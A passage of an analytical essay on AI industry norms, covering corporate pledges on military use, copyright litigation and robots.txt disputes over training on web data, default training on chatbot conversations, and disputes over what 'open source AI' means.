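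On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue, having previously argued that its contracts complied with it. Its executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that companies and governments that shared their values should work together to support national security. Some of Google's rivals had already moved in the same direction. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November.

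### Can an insincere promise bind a company?

Defenders of voluntary pledges reply that even an insincere promise can restrain the company that makes it. Once a company has made a pledge, critics need only show that it has broken its word, without having to argue that the practice is wrong. Meyer and Rowan similarly observed in 1977 that an organisation that promises reform makes its present arrangements look illegitimate.

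Employees have used companies' pledges to challenge their decisions. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter arguing that the company's military contracts conflicted with its AI principles. They had a standard to appeal to because Google had written one, but they couldn't make the company follow it, and Google dropped it nine months later.

Courts can do more if a promise is specific enough. In 1998 Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike, alleging that it had made false public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that such statements were commercial speech, so laws against misleading advertising could apply to them. Nike settled the following year for $1.5 million. The Federal Trade Commission's case against Facebook over its privacy settings was also based on what Facebook had told its users.

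A vague promise is much harder to enforce in court than a specific one. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's ethics code while publicly promoting it. The judges considered the code aspirational rather than a claim that everyone at the company obeyed it. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer principles to specific commitments. It is also hard to accuse a company of deception if it withdraws a promise openly, as Google did.

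Legislators can also use a pledge against the industry that made it. Once most companies in an industry have publicly promised to do something, they can hardly argue that a law requiring it would be impossible to follow.

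## Has wide practice made training on public data acceptable?

Developers trained nearly all large AI models on text and pictures they had copied from the web without asking permission. They collect this material with crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they find. Most writers and artists heard about the practice only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when much of the copying was already done.

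The practice view predicts that people will come to accept copying because it is so common, as they accepted cars in the street. The enforcement view predicts that the outcome will depend on judges, who can make copying expensive, and on website owners, if they can keep crawlers out.

### How the companies defend it

In June 2024, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, made the broadest claim: that under "the social contract of that content since the '90s", anyone could copy what was on the open web, which he called "freeware" (SiliconANGLE, 2024). He made an exception for publishers who had told crawlers to index their pages only for search. He considered copying those pages a grey area for the courts.

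Freeware is software whose owner has chosen to give it away. Most people who put up a web page made no such choice, and copyright covers their words automatically. The understanding that existed in the 1990s concerned search engines, which copied pages and sent readers to them. A chatbot that answers the question itself may not send readers to those pages at all. Like Zuckerberg in 2010, Suleyman was promoting a norm by saying it already existed.

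In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI writes that it trains its models on "publicly available data", and that facts and knowledge belong to everyone. Copyright leaves facts free for anyone to use, but it protects an article's wording, which a developer also has to copy to train on the article. "Publicly available" is ambiguous, since it could include a pirated novel on a file-sharing site.

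The most persuasive part of the defence is the comparison with human learning. A novelist who has read a thousand thrillers owes their authors nothing beyond the price of the books. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that OpenAI and Microsoft say their models similarly learn from works instead of reproducing them. William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, accepted the comparison in June 2025. He likened authors' fear of competition from a trained model to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write. Two days later Vince Chhabria, a judge in the same court, rejected the comparison because a model, unlike a schoolchild, can help one person produce countless competing works in almost no time. We let people learn freely from books partly because people are slow, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the same rule should apply to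 a machine.

OpenAI also told a House of Lords committee, in evidence made public in January 2024, that it would be impossible to train today's leading models without copyrighted material. In 2025 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and its partners trained two small models only on openly licensed and public-domain text. The models performed about as well as Meta's 2023 models of the same size. So a developer can build a useful model without unlicensed material, but nobody has shown that it can build a leading one. Even if the material is necessary, it doesn't follow that it should be free, since businesses ordinarily pay for the inputs they need.

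The last argument in the defence is national competition. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House that America could lose the AI race to China if its developers could no longer rely on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. That October the Chamber of Progress, a lobby group with funding from large technology companies, urged the administration to intervene in the copyright lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025).

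On 1 September 2026 the US Department of Justice told a New York court that training on copyrighted text is fair use. In its filing, available in The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), the department argued that licence fees would handicap American companies against foreign rivals, and that perhaps only the largest companies could afford them. The AI companies' description of training is now also the official position of the federal government's lawyers, though this doesn't prove that lobbying worked, since the administration already wanted a strong AI industry.

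The department took no position on whether a licensing system would be feasible. Its argument is also about what benefits the country, which doesn't settle what developers owe authors. For example, a government can take a farmer's field to build a road and still pay the farmer.

### What creators and publishers want instead

Creators and publishers describe the same copying as taking people's work without consent, credit or payment. The Association of American Publishers and three other groups told the New York court that fair use should not excuse unpaid copying where licensing is practical, as Albanese reports in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus Briefs* (2026). They argue that such copying moves value from those who paid for the work to an industry that took none of the risk.

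The demands for consent, payment and credit can conflict. A compulsory scheme, in which developers pay into a fund and may then use everything, would satisfy a textbook publisher that is happy to sell, but not a poet who wants no part in AI and needs a right to refuse. Credit is the hardest demand to meet, because a model's answer may draw a little on millions of pages. The Justice Department also objects that fees would be unfair, because a disproportionate share would go to old media companies, which have published the most.

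Some groups outside the technology industry also support the AI companies. Albanese counted 52 briefs from outsiders by the 30 October deadline, of which 26 supported the authors and publishers, 18 supported OpenAI and Microsoft, and 8 were neutral. The American Library Association and Authors Alliance, a group of writers who favour wide access to their work, sided with OpenAI. Libraries rely on fair use themselves, so a ruling that narrows it could harm them too.

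### Why crawlers obeyed a request

Since the mid-1990s, website owners have been able to refuse crawlers by publishing a short text file called robots.txt. The file lists the parts of the site that a particular crawler, or every crawler, should not fetch. To refuse OpenAI, for example, the owner names its crawler, GPTBot, and adds a line below that rules out the whole site. Compliant crawlers read the file before fetching anything else, but it does not block a crawler that ignores it.

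Search engines nevertheless obeyed such files for decades. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) gives several practical reasons. Obeying the files kept crawlers from overloading small servers and from visiting useless pages, such as endless online calendars. It also gave site owners less reason to fight crawlers by technical means. Most sites also wanted to appear in search results. Because both sides gained, a request was enough, as with the conventions that spread so easily in Centola's experiments.

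AI crawlers copied the same pages but offered the owners little or nothing in return, and many owners responded by withdrawing permission. Longpre and colleagues measured how quickly this happened by examining about 14,000 of the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three large public collections of web text used for training. Nearly 4,000 of these sites were the largest sources, and 10,000 were a random sample of the rest. The researchers used an internet archive's monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site as closed if it completely shut out the crawler of at least one AI developer or web archive.

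In mid-2023, about 1 per cent of the text in the three collections came from closed sites. By April 2024, 5 to 7 per cent did. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent in a year, and among large news sites it rose from 3 to nearly 45 per cent. The sharpest rise came just after OpenAI and Google gave site owners names they could use to refuse the companies' AI crawlers.

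Owners blocked some crawlers far more than others. Among C4's largest sources, sites with 25.9 per cent of the text blocked OpenAI, compared with 13.3 per cent for Anthropic, 9.8 per cent for Google's AI crawler and 4.1 per cent for Meta. Only 1 per cent blocked Google's search crawler, which supports the idea that owners objected to losing the old exchange rather than to copying itself. The figures also suggest that being well known made a developer more likely to be blocked. Owners could block a crawler when its developer had announced it and explained how to refuse it, while lesser-known developers escaped.

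These figures measure what site owners asked for, not what crawlers did. They also don't show that everyone consented before 2023, and Longpre and colleagues explicitly don't claim that. Many owners had probably never heard of AI training. The refusals also came late. The pages in C4 date from April 2019, so a site that began refusing crawlers in 2024 protected only what it published afterwards. Companies that had copied pages early kept their copies, while newcomers and academic researchers found more of the web closed to them.

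### From asking to blocking

Later measurements suggest that crawlers now comply with robots.txt less often. TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging AI companies, reported that the share of AI crawler requests ignoring the file rose from 3.3 per cent at the end of 2024 to about 13 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit benefits financially from concern about this problem, but researchers at Duke University, who studied visits to the university's websites in 2025, also found that crawlers complied with strict instructions less often than mild ones, and that some AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all.

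American law gives owners little help with this. In December 2025 Sidney Stein, the judge in the New York case, dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had unlawfully circumvented its robots.txt files. The law Ziff Davis relied on protects only measures that block access, and Stein compared a robots.txt file to a "keep off the grass" sign.

Some website owners have therefore turned to companies that can block AI crawlers for them. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. It also started testing a system that demands payment from crawlers when they request a page. A month later it accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawlers to get past such blocks, which Perplexity disputed. Like Apple in the dispute over app tracking, Cloudflare is a private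 company with its own commercial interests, but it can refuse access without waiting for a court, as long as it recognises the crawler.

### What judges have decided about training

To decide whether copying is fair use, American judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Copyright owners rely mainly on the market effect, while developers rely mainly on the purpose, arguing that their use is "transformative" because it does something new with the work. A model that writes computer code, for example, does something very different from the novels it trained on.

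In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. Alsup, who compared training to teaching, ruled in June 2025 that the training was highly transformative and a fair use. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but only because the thirteen authors who sued had presented almost no evidence that Meta's models harmed their sales. He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases, because a model can flood the market with competing work. IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) reports that the Justice Department called this reasoning "deeply flawed" in its filing.

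The first ruling by an appeals court went against the company that did the training. Ross Intelligence had trained a search engine for lawyers partly on headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters editors write for the Westlaw database. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, on 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected Ross's fair use defence. Ross had argued that it used the headnotes only to train a system and never displayed them. The judges considered the training an intermediate step towards a competing product, and called the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot (2026).

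The reach of this ruling is uncertain. Ross's system found passages in court opinions and wrote nothing of its own, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed that the case did not concern generative AI. Ross also competed directly with Westlaw, whereas Claude does not obviously compete with any one novel. Still, developers can no longer assume that courts will treat training as harmless because it happens out of sight. A newspaper could argue that a chatbot that summarises the day's news competes with it as Ross did with Westlaw.

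### What they have decided about pirated copies

Alsup considered how Anthropic obtained its books separately from the training. The company had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, which he ruled was fair use. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries and kept them as a permanent collection, which he ruled was not fair use, even though the company used some of them for lawful training.

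Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. A judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections (Pawlak, 2026, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*). Several appeals followed (Writer Beware, 2026, *Anthropic Settlement Update*). The settlement leaves the ruling on training in place, but that ruling does not bind judges in other cases, according to Silicon Canals.

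The settlement enforces an old norm against piracy at great expense, but does little for the new norm of consent and payment that the authors wanted. If Anthropic had bought a used copy of each of those books for $10, it would have spent about $5 million, and under Alsup's ruling it could then have lawfully scanned them and trained on them. The authors would have earned nothing from these second-hand sales, and nobody would have asked their permission.

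American judges disagree even about the piracy. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries, but Chhabria did not think this defeated its fair use defence, because the purpose was to train a model. He did not yet decide a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated files while downloading them.

### European courts and the right to refuse

In Europe, a 2019 directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out. Online, the opt-out must be machine-readable. This gives a signal like robots.txt some legal force, as California did for Global Privacy Control. Recital 106 of the AI Act extends the obligation to respect opt-outs to companies that train elsewhere and offer their models in Europe. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, contrasts this with the American government's position.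 A recital explains a law but isn't binding by itself, so a court may need to settle how far it reaches.

German courts have begun to apply these rules. In December 2025 a higher court in Hamburg rejected a photographer's claim against LAION, a non-profit that had assembled a large dataset of links to pictures. The agency that displayed his picture had forbidden automated copying in ordinary prose, which the court did not consider machine-readable by the standards of 2021. An owner in Europe who clearly forbids copying may therefore still lose a claim if the refusal is not machine-readable.

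Judges also disagree on what a trained model contains. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced much of the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple requests, so the court concluded that OpenAI's models had stored them. It also held that the copyright exception for automated analysis did not cover this storage. A week earlier the High Court in London had found that Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images, stored no copies of the photographs in its training data. Getty Images, which had sued the model's developer, Stability AI, had already dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any of the training took place in Britain. British law on training therefore remained unsettled. Neither judgment was final when issued.

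The Munich ruling threatens the "learning" frame more than any argument about fairness does. If a model can reproduce a song, it contains something that a judge can recognise as a copy. Developers have therefore worked to stop their models from reproducing training material, and the Justice Department's filing separates training from output. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, Sag (2026), a law professor who mostly agrees with the filing, identifies this separation as central to its argument.

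### Paying for what they say is free

Many developers now pay for some of their data. OpenAI lists agreements with more than 20 publishers, including Axel Springer, Condé Nast and News Corp. The News Corp deal was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 to use a book for three years, with half going to the author.

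These deals don't prove that developers accept a duty to pay, because a licence often buys more than permission to train. It can also give the developer articles behind a paywall, a live feed of news, or a way to avoid a possible lawsuit. The Justice Department also notes that publishers can sell special access whether or not training is fair use. OpenAI pays News Corp but calls the New York Times' claim "an undeserved payday", and these positions are consistent if it is paying News Corp for access.

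The deals could still change the law. If publishers regularly sell training licences, they can argue that a developer who trains without one deprives them of a fee. The trial judge in the Ross case accepted a version of this argument, holding that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough, whether or not Thomson Reuters had itself used the data for training (Ballard Spahr, 2025). Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost licence fees. Chhabria thought counting them would be circular, because a fee is due only if the owner already has the right to charge it. Common practice can therefore influence judges for or against payment, and developers have a reason to describe their agreements as partnerships.

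New standards are meant to extend payment to smaller sites. Really Simple Licensing, which Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and others launched in September 2025, lets a site add terms to its robots.txt file, such as a price for each crawl or a fee each time a model uses its work. At the launch, no large AI developer had agreed to honour it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has been working on a common vocabulary that sites can use to say they allow search but not training. A clearer signal would leave developers with one less excuse for ignoring it, but Do Not Track was also a clear signal, and it failed because hardly anyone had to obey it.

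In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed a European code of practice that commits them to follow robots.txt. Meta refused to sign. The signatories agreed partly because European law already leaned toward requiring this, so their signatures are weak evidence that companies would follow robots.txt without legal pressure.

### Conversations with chatbots

What people type into a chatbot is not public, so a company can't defend training on it by calling it public data. Developers rely instead on their agreements with users, which they write and can change.

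In March 2023 Zoom, the video-meeting company, changed its terms of service to give itself broad rights over customers' content, including for machine learning. Few people noticed until August, when a blog post drew attention to the wording. Doctors, teachers and others who used Zoom for confidential conversations threatened to leave. Within about a week Zoom had changed the terms again and promised not to train AI models on customers' audio, video or chats.

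Two years later several AI companies went further and met less resistance. Anthropic had not previously trained on ordinary users' conversations without their permission, and in August 2025 it asked them to choose whether to allow it. The notice had a prominent button for accepting the new terms and a smaller switch, already on, that allowed training. If users left the switch on, Anthropic would keep their conversations for up to five years instead of 30 days. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University examined the privacy policies of six leading American developers that year and found that all six appeared to train on people's chats by default. OpenAI had done so since ChatGPT's early days, and had added a way to refuse in April 2023.

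People may have become used to the idea by 2025, but the two cases also differed in who could punish the company. Zoom's change affected hospitals and businesses, which could move their meetings to Microsoft or Google. The 2025 changes mostly exempted business customers, whose contracts forbid such training, and applied to individuals, who have less power and are less likely to read a notice. If habit were the whole explanation, developers could have included businesses too. Their decision to leave out the customers most able to object supports the enforcement view.

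The default also makes acceptance hard to measure. Someone who leaves the switch on may approve of training, may have clicked the large button without reading, or may feel unable to control what companies do with their data, which Draper and Turow call digital resignation. Users also can't consent on behalf of the people they discuss. A man who asks a chatbot how to help his depressed sister may be content for the company to keep the conversation, even though his sister hasn't agreed to it.

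### Does the norm pass the four tests?

Developers openly accept training on public data. Microsoft, the image generator Midjourney and the video generator Runway have all backed OpenAI's position in the New York case, but these companies do the copying or depend on it. When the British government proposed to let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owner objected, only 3 per cent of those who answered its online consultation chose that option, while 88 per cent wanted developers to need a licence in every case. In a 2023 survey by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, 90 per cent of the writers who replied said that authors should be paid when developers train on their work. Neither was a poll of the public, and creative workers had the most reason to answer both. The results therefore show how firmly the affected group rejects the norm, but are little evidence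 of what anyone else thinks.

Firms still defend training on public data, which is also evidence that it has not become accepted. OpenAI publishes a long defence of its training, while a newspaper that blocks its crawler does not need to explain itself. Adobe advertises that it trained its Firefly image model on licensed and public-domain pictures, which would make little sense as a selling point if customers saw nothing wrong with the common practice.

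Developers argue that training falls outside copyright, and rarely attack copyright itself. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, they dispute how the norm applies, not whether it is valid. Such disputes don't necessarily weaken a norm, so the duty to respect authors' rights could survive even if courts decide that training does not breach it.

Penalties have depended on what the developer did. Anthropic paid heavily for pirated books, and a crawler that ignores refusals may be blocked. Developers that copy ordinary web pages have so far faced lawsuits but no comparable loss. Website owners have withdrawn permission, and developers have bought licences and given their crawlers names. Few of these changes are what Suleyman's "social contract" would lead us to expect. Developers still train on most of what they can collect.

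Wide practice has made training on public data hard to reverse, but not acceptable to the people whose work AI companies use. In this respect, training resembles online tracking more than driving. The car industry could win over pedestrians by turning them into drivers, and AI companies may win over writers in a similar way, since many now use chatbots. But writers may still lose readers to the chatbots they use, whereas pedestrians who became drivers gained the use of the street.

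The New York case is the most likely to settle the legal dispute in the United States. In September 2026 both sides asked Judge Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the New York Times argues that OpenAI's products replace its journalism, and that Stein should follow the Supreme Court and his own appeals court instead of the two Californian rulings. His decision may depend heavily on evidence of lost sales, which is still thin. In October he struck out a study suggesting that AI-generated books were displacing those written by humans. OpenAI had complained that the study's author did not disclose a conflict of interest over funding. The author denies any conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose the request to exclude the study. The losing side is likely to appeal.

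A ruling for OpenAI would also help show which explanation is right. If developers then stopped paying for material they could lawfully copy, it would suggest that they had been paying to avoid lawsuits, as the enforcement view holds. If they kept paying for archives that are free to read, consent and payment would matter to them apart from the law. And if publishers reopened their sites to AI crawlers without getting anything in return, that would be the best evidence yet for the practice view.

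## Who decides what counts as open AI?

A developer can call its model open without releasing its training data. In July 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, released a language model called Llama 2 for download and described it as "open source". Programmers had used that term in a fairly exact sense for 25 years, and the organisation that maintains the definition said within days that Llama 2 didn't meet it. Meta kept using the term. The dispute tests whether a company with a popular product can change the meaning of a term that an established community has already defined.

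The "open source" label was valuable to AI companies because programmers think well of open-source software and often improve it without pay. The European Union's AI Act later gave developers of open-source models fewer legal duties.

### What a developer can release

A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the training process adjusts until the model gives good answers. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access. A hospital that buys access has to send its questions to the company, and it can no longer use the model if the company withdraws it.

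If the developer publishes the weights, the hospital can run the model on its own computers, so no patient's record leaves the building. It can also train the model further on its own notes (fine-tuning), and nobody can take the model back. But the hospital can learn very little from the weights about what the model was trained on. Without the training data, it can't check whether that data included many elderly patients or the exam questions it uses to test the model. With the data and the training code, another developer with enough computing power could build a similar model and leave out whatever it objects to.

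A model's licence can restrict what people do with it even if they have the weights, code and data. For example, a hospital may have no right to sell its adapted version to another hospital.

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) observes that people often equate open AI with open weights. This suits a developer that wants to publish only the weights.

### One definition for software and another for AI

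The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit founded in 1998, lists ten conditions for open-source software licences. The program must come with its source code, in the form a programmer would prefer to edit, and anyone may change it and pass it on. The fifth and sixth conditions forbid discrimination against any person, group or field of work, so a licence cannot exclude arms makers, for example. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) explains that software is either open source or it is not.

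In 1999, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) gave up trying to register "open source" as a trademark because the phrase was too descriptive, so it can't sue a company for misusing it. Its definition has influence because companies, governments and lawyers treat it as the standard.

Nobody was sure what the equivalent of source code was for an AI model. Engineers usually change a finished model by adjusting its weights, not its original training data, but they need the data to fully understand or rebuild the model. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) planned to settle the question by 2025. OSI recalls that its partners found this too slow, because companies were already misusing the term "open source AI" and European regulators might define it first. Its board therefore set a deadline of October 2024.

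The result, published on 28 October 2024, requires a developer to release the weights, the code for preparing the data and training the model, and enough information about the data for a "skilled person" to build a substantially equivalent system. Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes:

- Open data, which anyone may copy and pass on. The developer must share it.
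- Public data, which others can inspect for as long as it stays online. The developer must say where it is.
- Obtainable data, which others can get, perhaps for a fee. Again the developer must say where.
- Data that nobody may share, such as medical records. The developer must describe it in enough detail for, say, a hospital to assemble a similar set from its own patients.

The last class drew most of the objections. BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) called the missing data requirement a gap that someone would eventually have to fill. The Free Software Foundation, an older group with stricter principles, holds that a machine-learning application isn't free unless its training data is free too. On this view, describing the data is not enough, just as describing a program's source code would not make the program open source.

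OSI replies that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Laws that let a developer train on a work often don't let it distribute copies. For example, a developer that relies on fair use to train on newspaper articles could hardly republish them all. The reply is good, but the result is awkward, because a developer that trained on material nobody else can obtain may call its AI open source, just as one that published everything may.

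Even this compromise excluded most well-known models. When volunteers tested the definition, five models or model families passed: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's older T5. Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and the French company Mistral's Mixtral failed. Open Future, a European think tank, thought the definition was valuable mainly because it took a clear stance on what is not open source (*The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward*, 2024).

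### Meta's case for calling Llama open source

Meta offered the first Llama in February 2023 only to researchers who applied for it, but someone leaked the weights within about a week. Llama 2's licence allowed free commercial use, but companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model needed its permission. The licence also barred users from improving rival language models with Llama 2's output, and a separate policy listed forbidden purposes.

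In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative accepted that Meta might want to keep competitors from using Llama, but said that this restriction meant the licence was not open source. It wrote that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". It also pointed out that the uses the licence prohibited included work on critical infrastructure and controlled drugs, some of which might do a great deal of good.

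Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made his fullest case for open models in July 2024, in his letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He published it with Llama 3.1, whose largest version rivalled the best closed models. He wrote that technology companies had once sold their own closed versions of the Unix operating system, until they were all overtaken by Linux, which was free and which anyone could modify. He expected AI to go the same way. He argued that developers wanted models that they could adapt and run without exposing their data, and that no supplier could take away. He also argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them.

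Zuckerberg acknowledged that giving models away served Meta's own interest. Meta's business wasn't selling access to them, so it lost little revenue. Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he didn't want to depend on a competitor again. According to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason'*, he thought Meta's models could become the industry standard only if they stayed open "generation after generation".

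The comparison between Llama and Linux is fairly accurate on cost and control, but it fails on licensing and inspection. Google built its Android phones on Linux without needing anyone's permission, but it would have needed Meta's permission to use Llama. Anyone can read Linux's source code, while nobody outside Meta could read Llama's training data.

*The future of open source will be messy* gives the best defence of Meta, arguing that the cap on users is a "meaningless footnote" for 99.99 per cent of Llama's developers, who will use whatever gets their product built. That is probably true of most of them today, but a start-up that builds on Llama may later want to sell itself to Google or Apple, which would then have to negotiate with Meta.

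Later licences were no closer to the definition. The Llama 3.1 licence let developers train other models on its output if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. Soon afterwards, Meta excluded people and companies based in the European Union from its models that handle images. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) article *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* accused Meta of trying to redefine the term for its own benefit. SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024) reported that Meta rejected OSI's AI definition as soon as it was published. According to a critical blog post, serendeep's *The Open Source AI Lie*, Google and Microsoft had agreed, when asked, to stop calling their restricted models open source.

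### How Meta became more selective

A year after his letter, Zuckerberg qualified it. He had previously argued that openness made AI safer, but in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, describe how Meta also hired a new research team and began to favour models that it could keep to itself and charge for. Outsiders can't tell how much of the shift was due to safety concerns and how much to commercial ones.

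In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model in a new series, without publishing its weights. In August it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, under a licence reported as "permissive" in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026). Zuckerberg used the term "open source" at least 16 times in an essay that day. In early September Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, then its best model. In October it announced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, but kept it closed for security and performance reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

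A few days later Meta did publish the weights of a large model, Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) calls the model "open-weight" throughout and never "open source".

The weaker name came with a licence that is stricter in some ways. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, explains that a company earning more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta to use the model in its products. The old cap affected only a few very large companies, but the new one, equivalent to $240 million a year, also affects medium-sized ones. Products must display the words "Built with Muse", and the conditions also cover the model's output. Lambert, who has long studied open models, expects many developers to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst offenders.

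### Measuring openness instead of declaring it

In *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University in the Netherlands audited more than 45 systems that generate text or pictures. They rated each system as open, partly open or closed on 14 criteria. Six criteria covered what the developer had released: the code, the original training data and weights, the data and weights from later fine-tuning, and the licence. Six covered documentation, such as scientific papers and a data sheet, and two covered ways of using the system.

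BloomZ, built by an international group of volunteer researchers, ranked near the top. Llama models ranked near the bottom, not far above ChatGPT, the closed system used for comparison. Many systems advertised as open were "open weight" at best, and their developers disclosed least about training and fine-tuning data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call this "open-washing". *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises their argument that companies gain the reputation and users that open source brings without meeting its standards.

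They also concluded, contrary to OSI, that openness comes in degrees. The license for BLOOM, the model on which BloomZ is based, forbids certain harmful uses, so BLOOM fails OSI's definition despite its excellent documentation. A scale gives its developers credit for what they published. But it also lets almost any company claim to be somewhat open, and a lawmaker who wants to treat open models differently still has to decide which models qualify.

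Later measurements suggest that disclosure has become rarer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that in 2025 models with open weights alone overtook fully open-source models for the first time. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academics at Stanford and other universities, the average score for large developers fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the compilers also changed the questions and added companies. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which all publish weights, scored below average.

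Open-washing doesn't seem to deceive the people who use the models most. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models on their own machines. Its members knew that "open" releases lacked data or code and argued about it in detail, but they cared more about whether a model was useful and under their control. The people most likely to be misled are those who never download a model, including some journalists and legislators.

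### OpenAI's attempt to make caution the norm

Four years before Llama 2, OpenAI tried to establish nearly the opposite norm. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs, but released only a version with less than a tenth of the full model's parameters. It feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It wanted other researchers to discuss when they should hold something back too.

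Many AI researchers were annoyed that OpenAI had withheld the full model, since they normally published theirs. Critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity and of shutting out academics who could have studied the risks. Others thought it sensible to practise caution on a model that was probably harmless. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full model, which had cost about $50,000 in computing to train. OpenAI published the original in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

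This episode shows how hard it is to establish a norm of restraint when almost anyone can be a critical actor. Two students could defeat the purpose of withholding GPT-2, but by the time a leading model cost many millions of dollars to train, only a few organisations could have done the same with a withheld model.

Leading developers did then start to withhold their models, as OpenAI had asked in 2019, but it's doubtful that they did so because of the norm it promoted with GPT-2. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 in 2020 and kept the weights, which let it block abusive users and earn money. In 2023 it refused to disclose even the size of GPT-4, citing competition and safety. A company that sells access to a model has a commercial reason to keep the weights secret, whether or not the model is dangerous.

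Hardly anyone now releases a model in stages over nine months, but developers that publish the weights of a large model are expected to explain why this is safe, which nobody demanded of the students in 2019. Meta, for example, gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because its weights would be public, and reported that the model met the thresholds for release in Meta's own safety framework.

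### What European law counts as open source

Critics suspected that Meta wanted the name "open source" partly for its legal benefits. The Decoder's *Meta accused of "open washing" AI models, clashing with open-source purists* mentions the charge that the company was exploiting regulatory loopholes. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. It exempts open-source developers from both requirements, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

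The exemption applies only if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. It doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption therefore stops applying at the point where frontier models begin.

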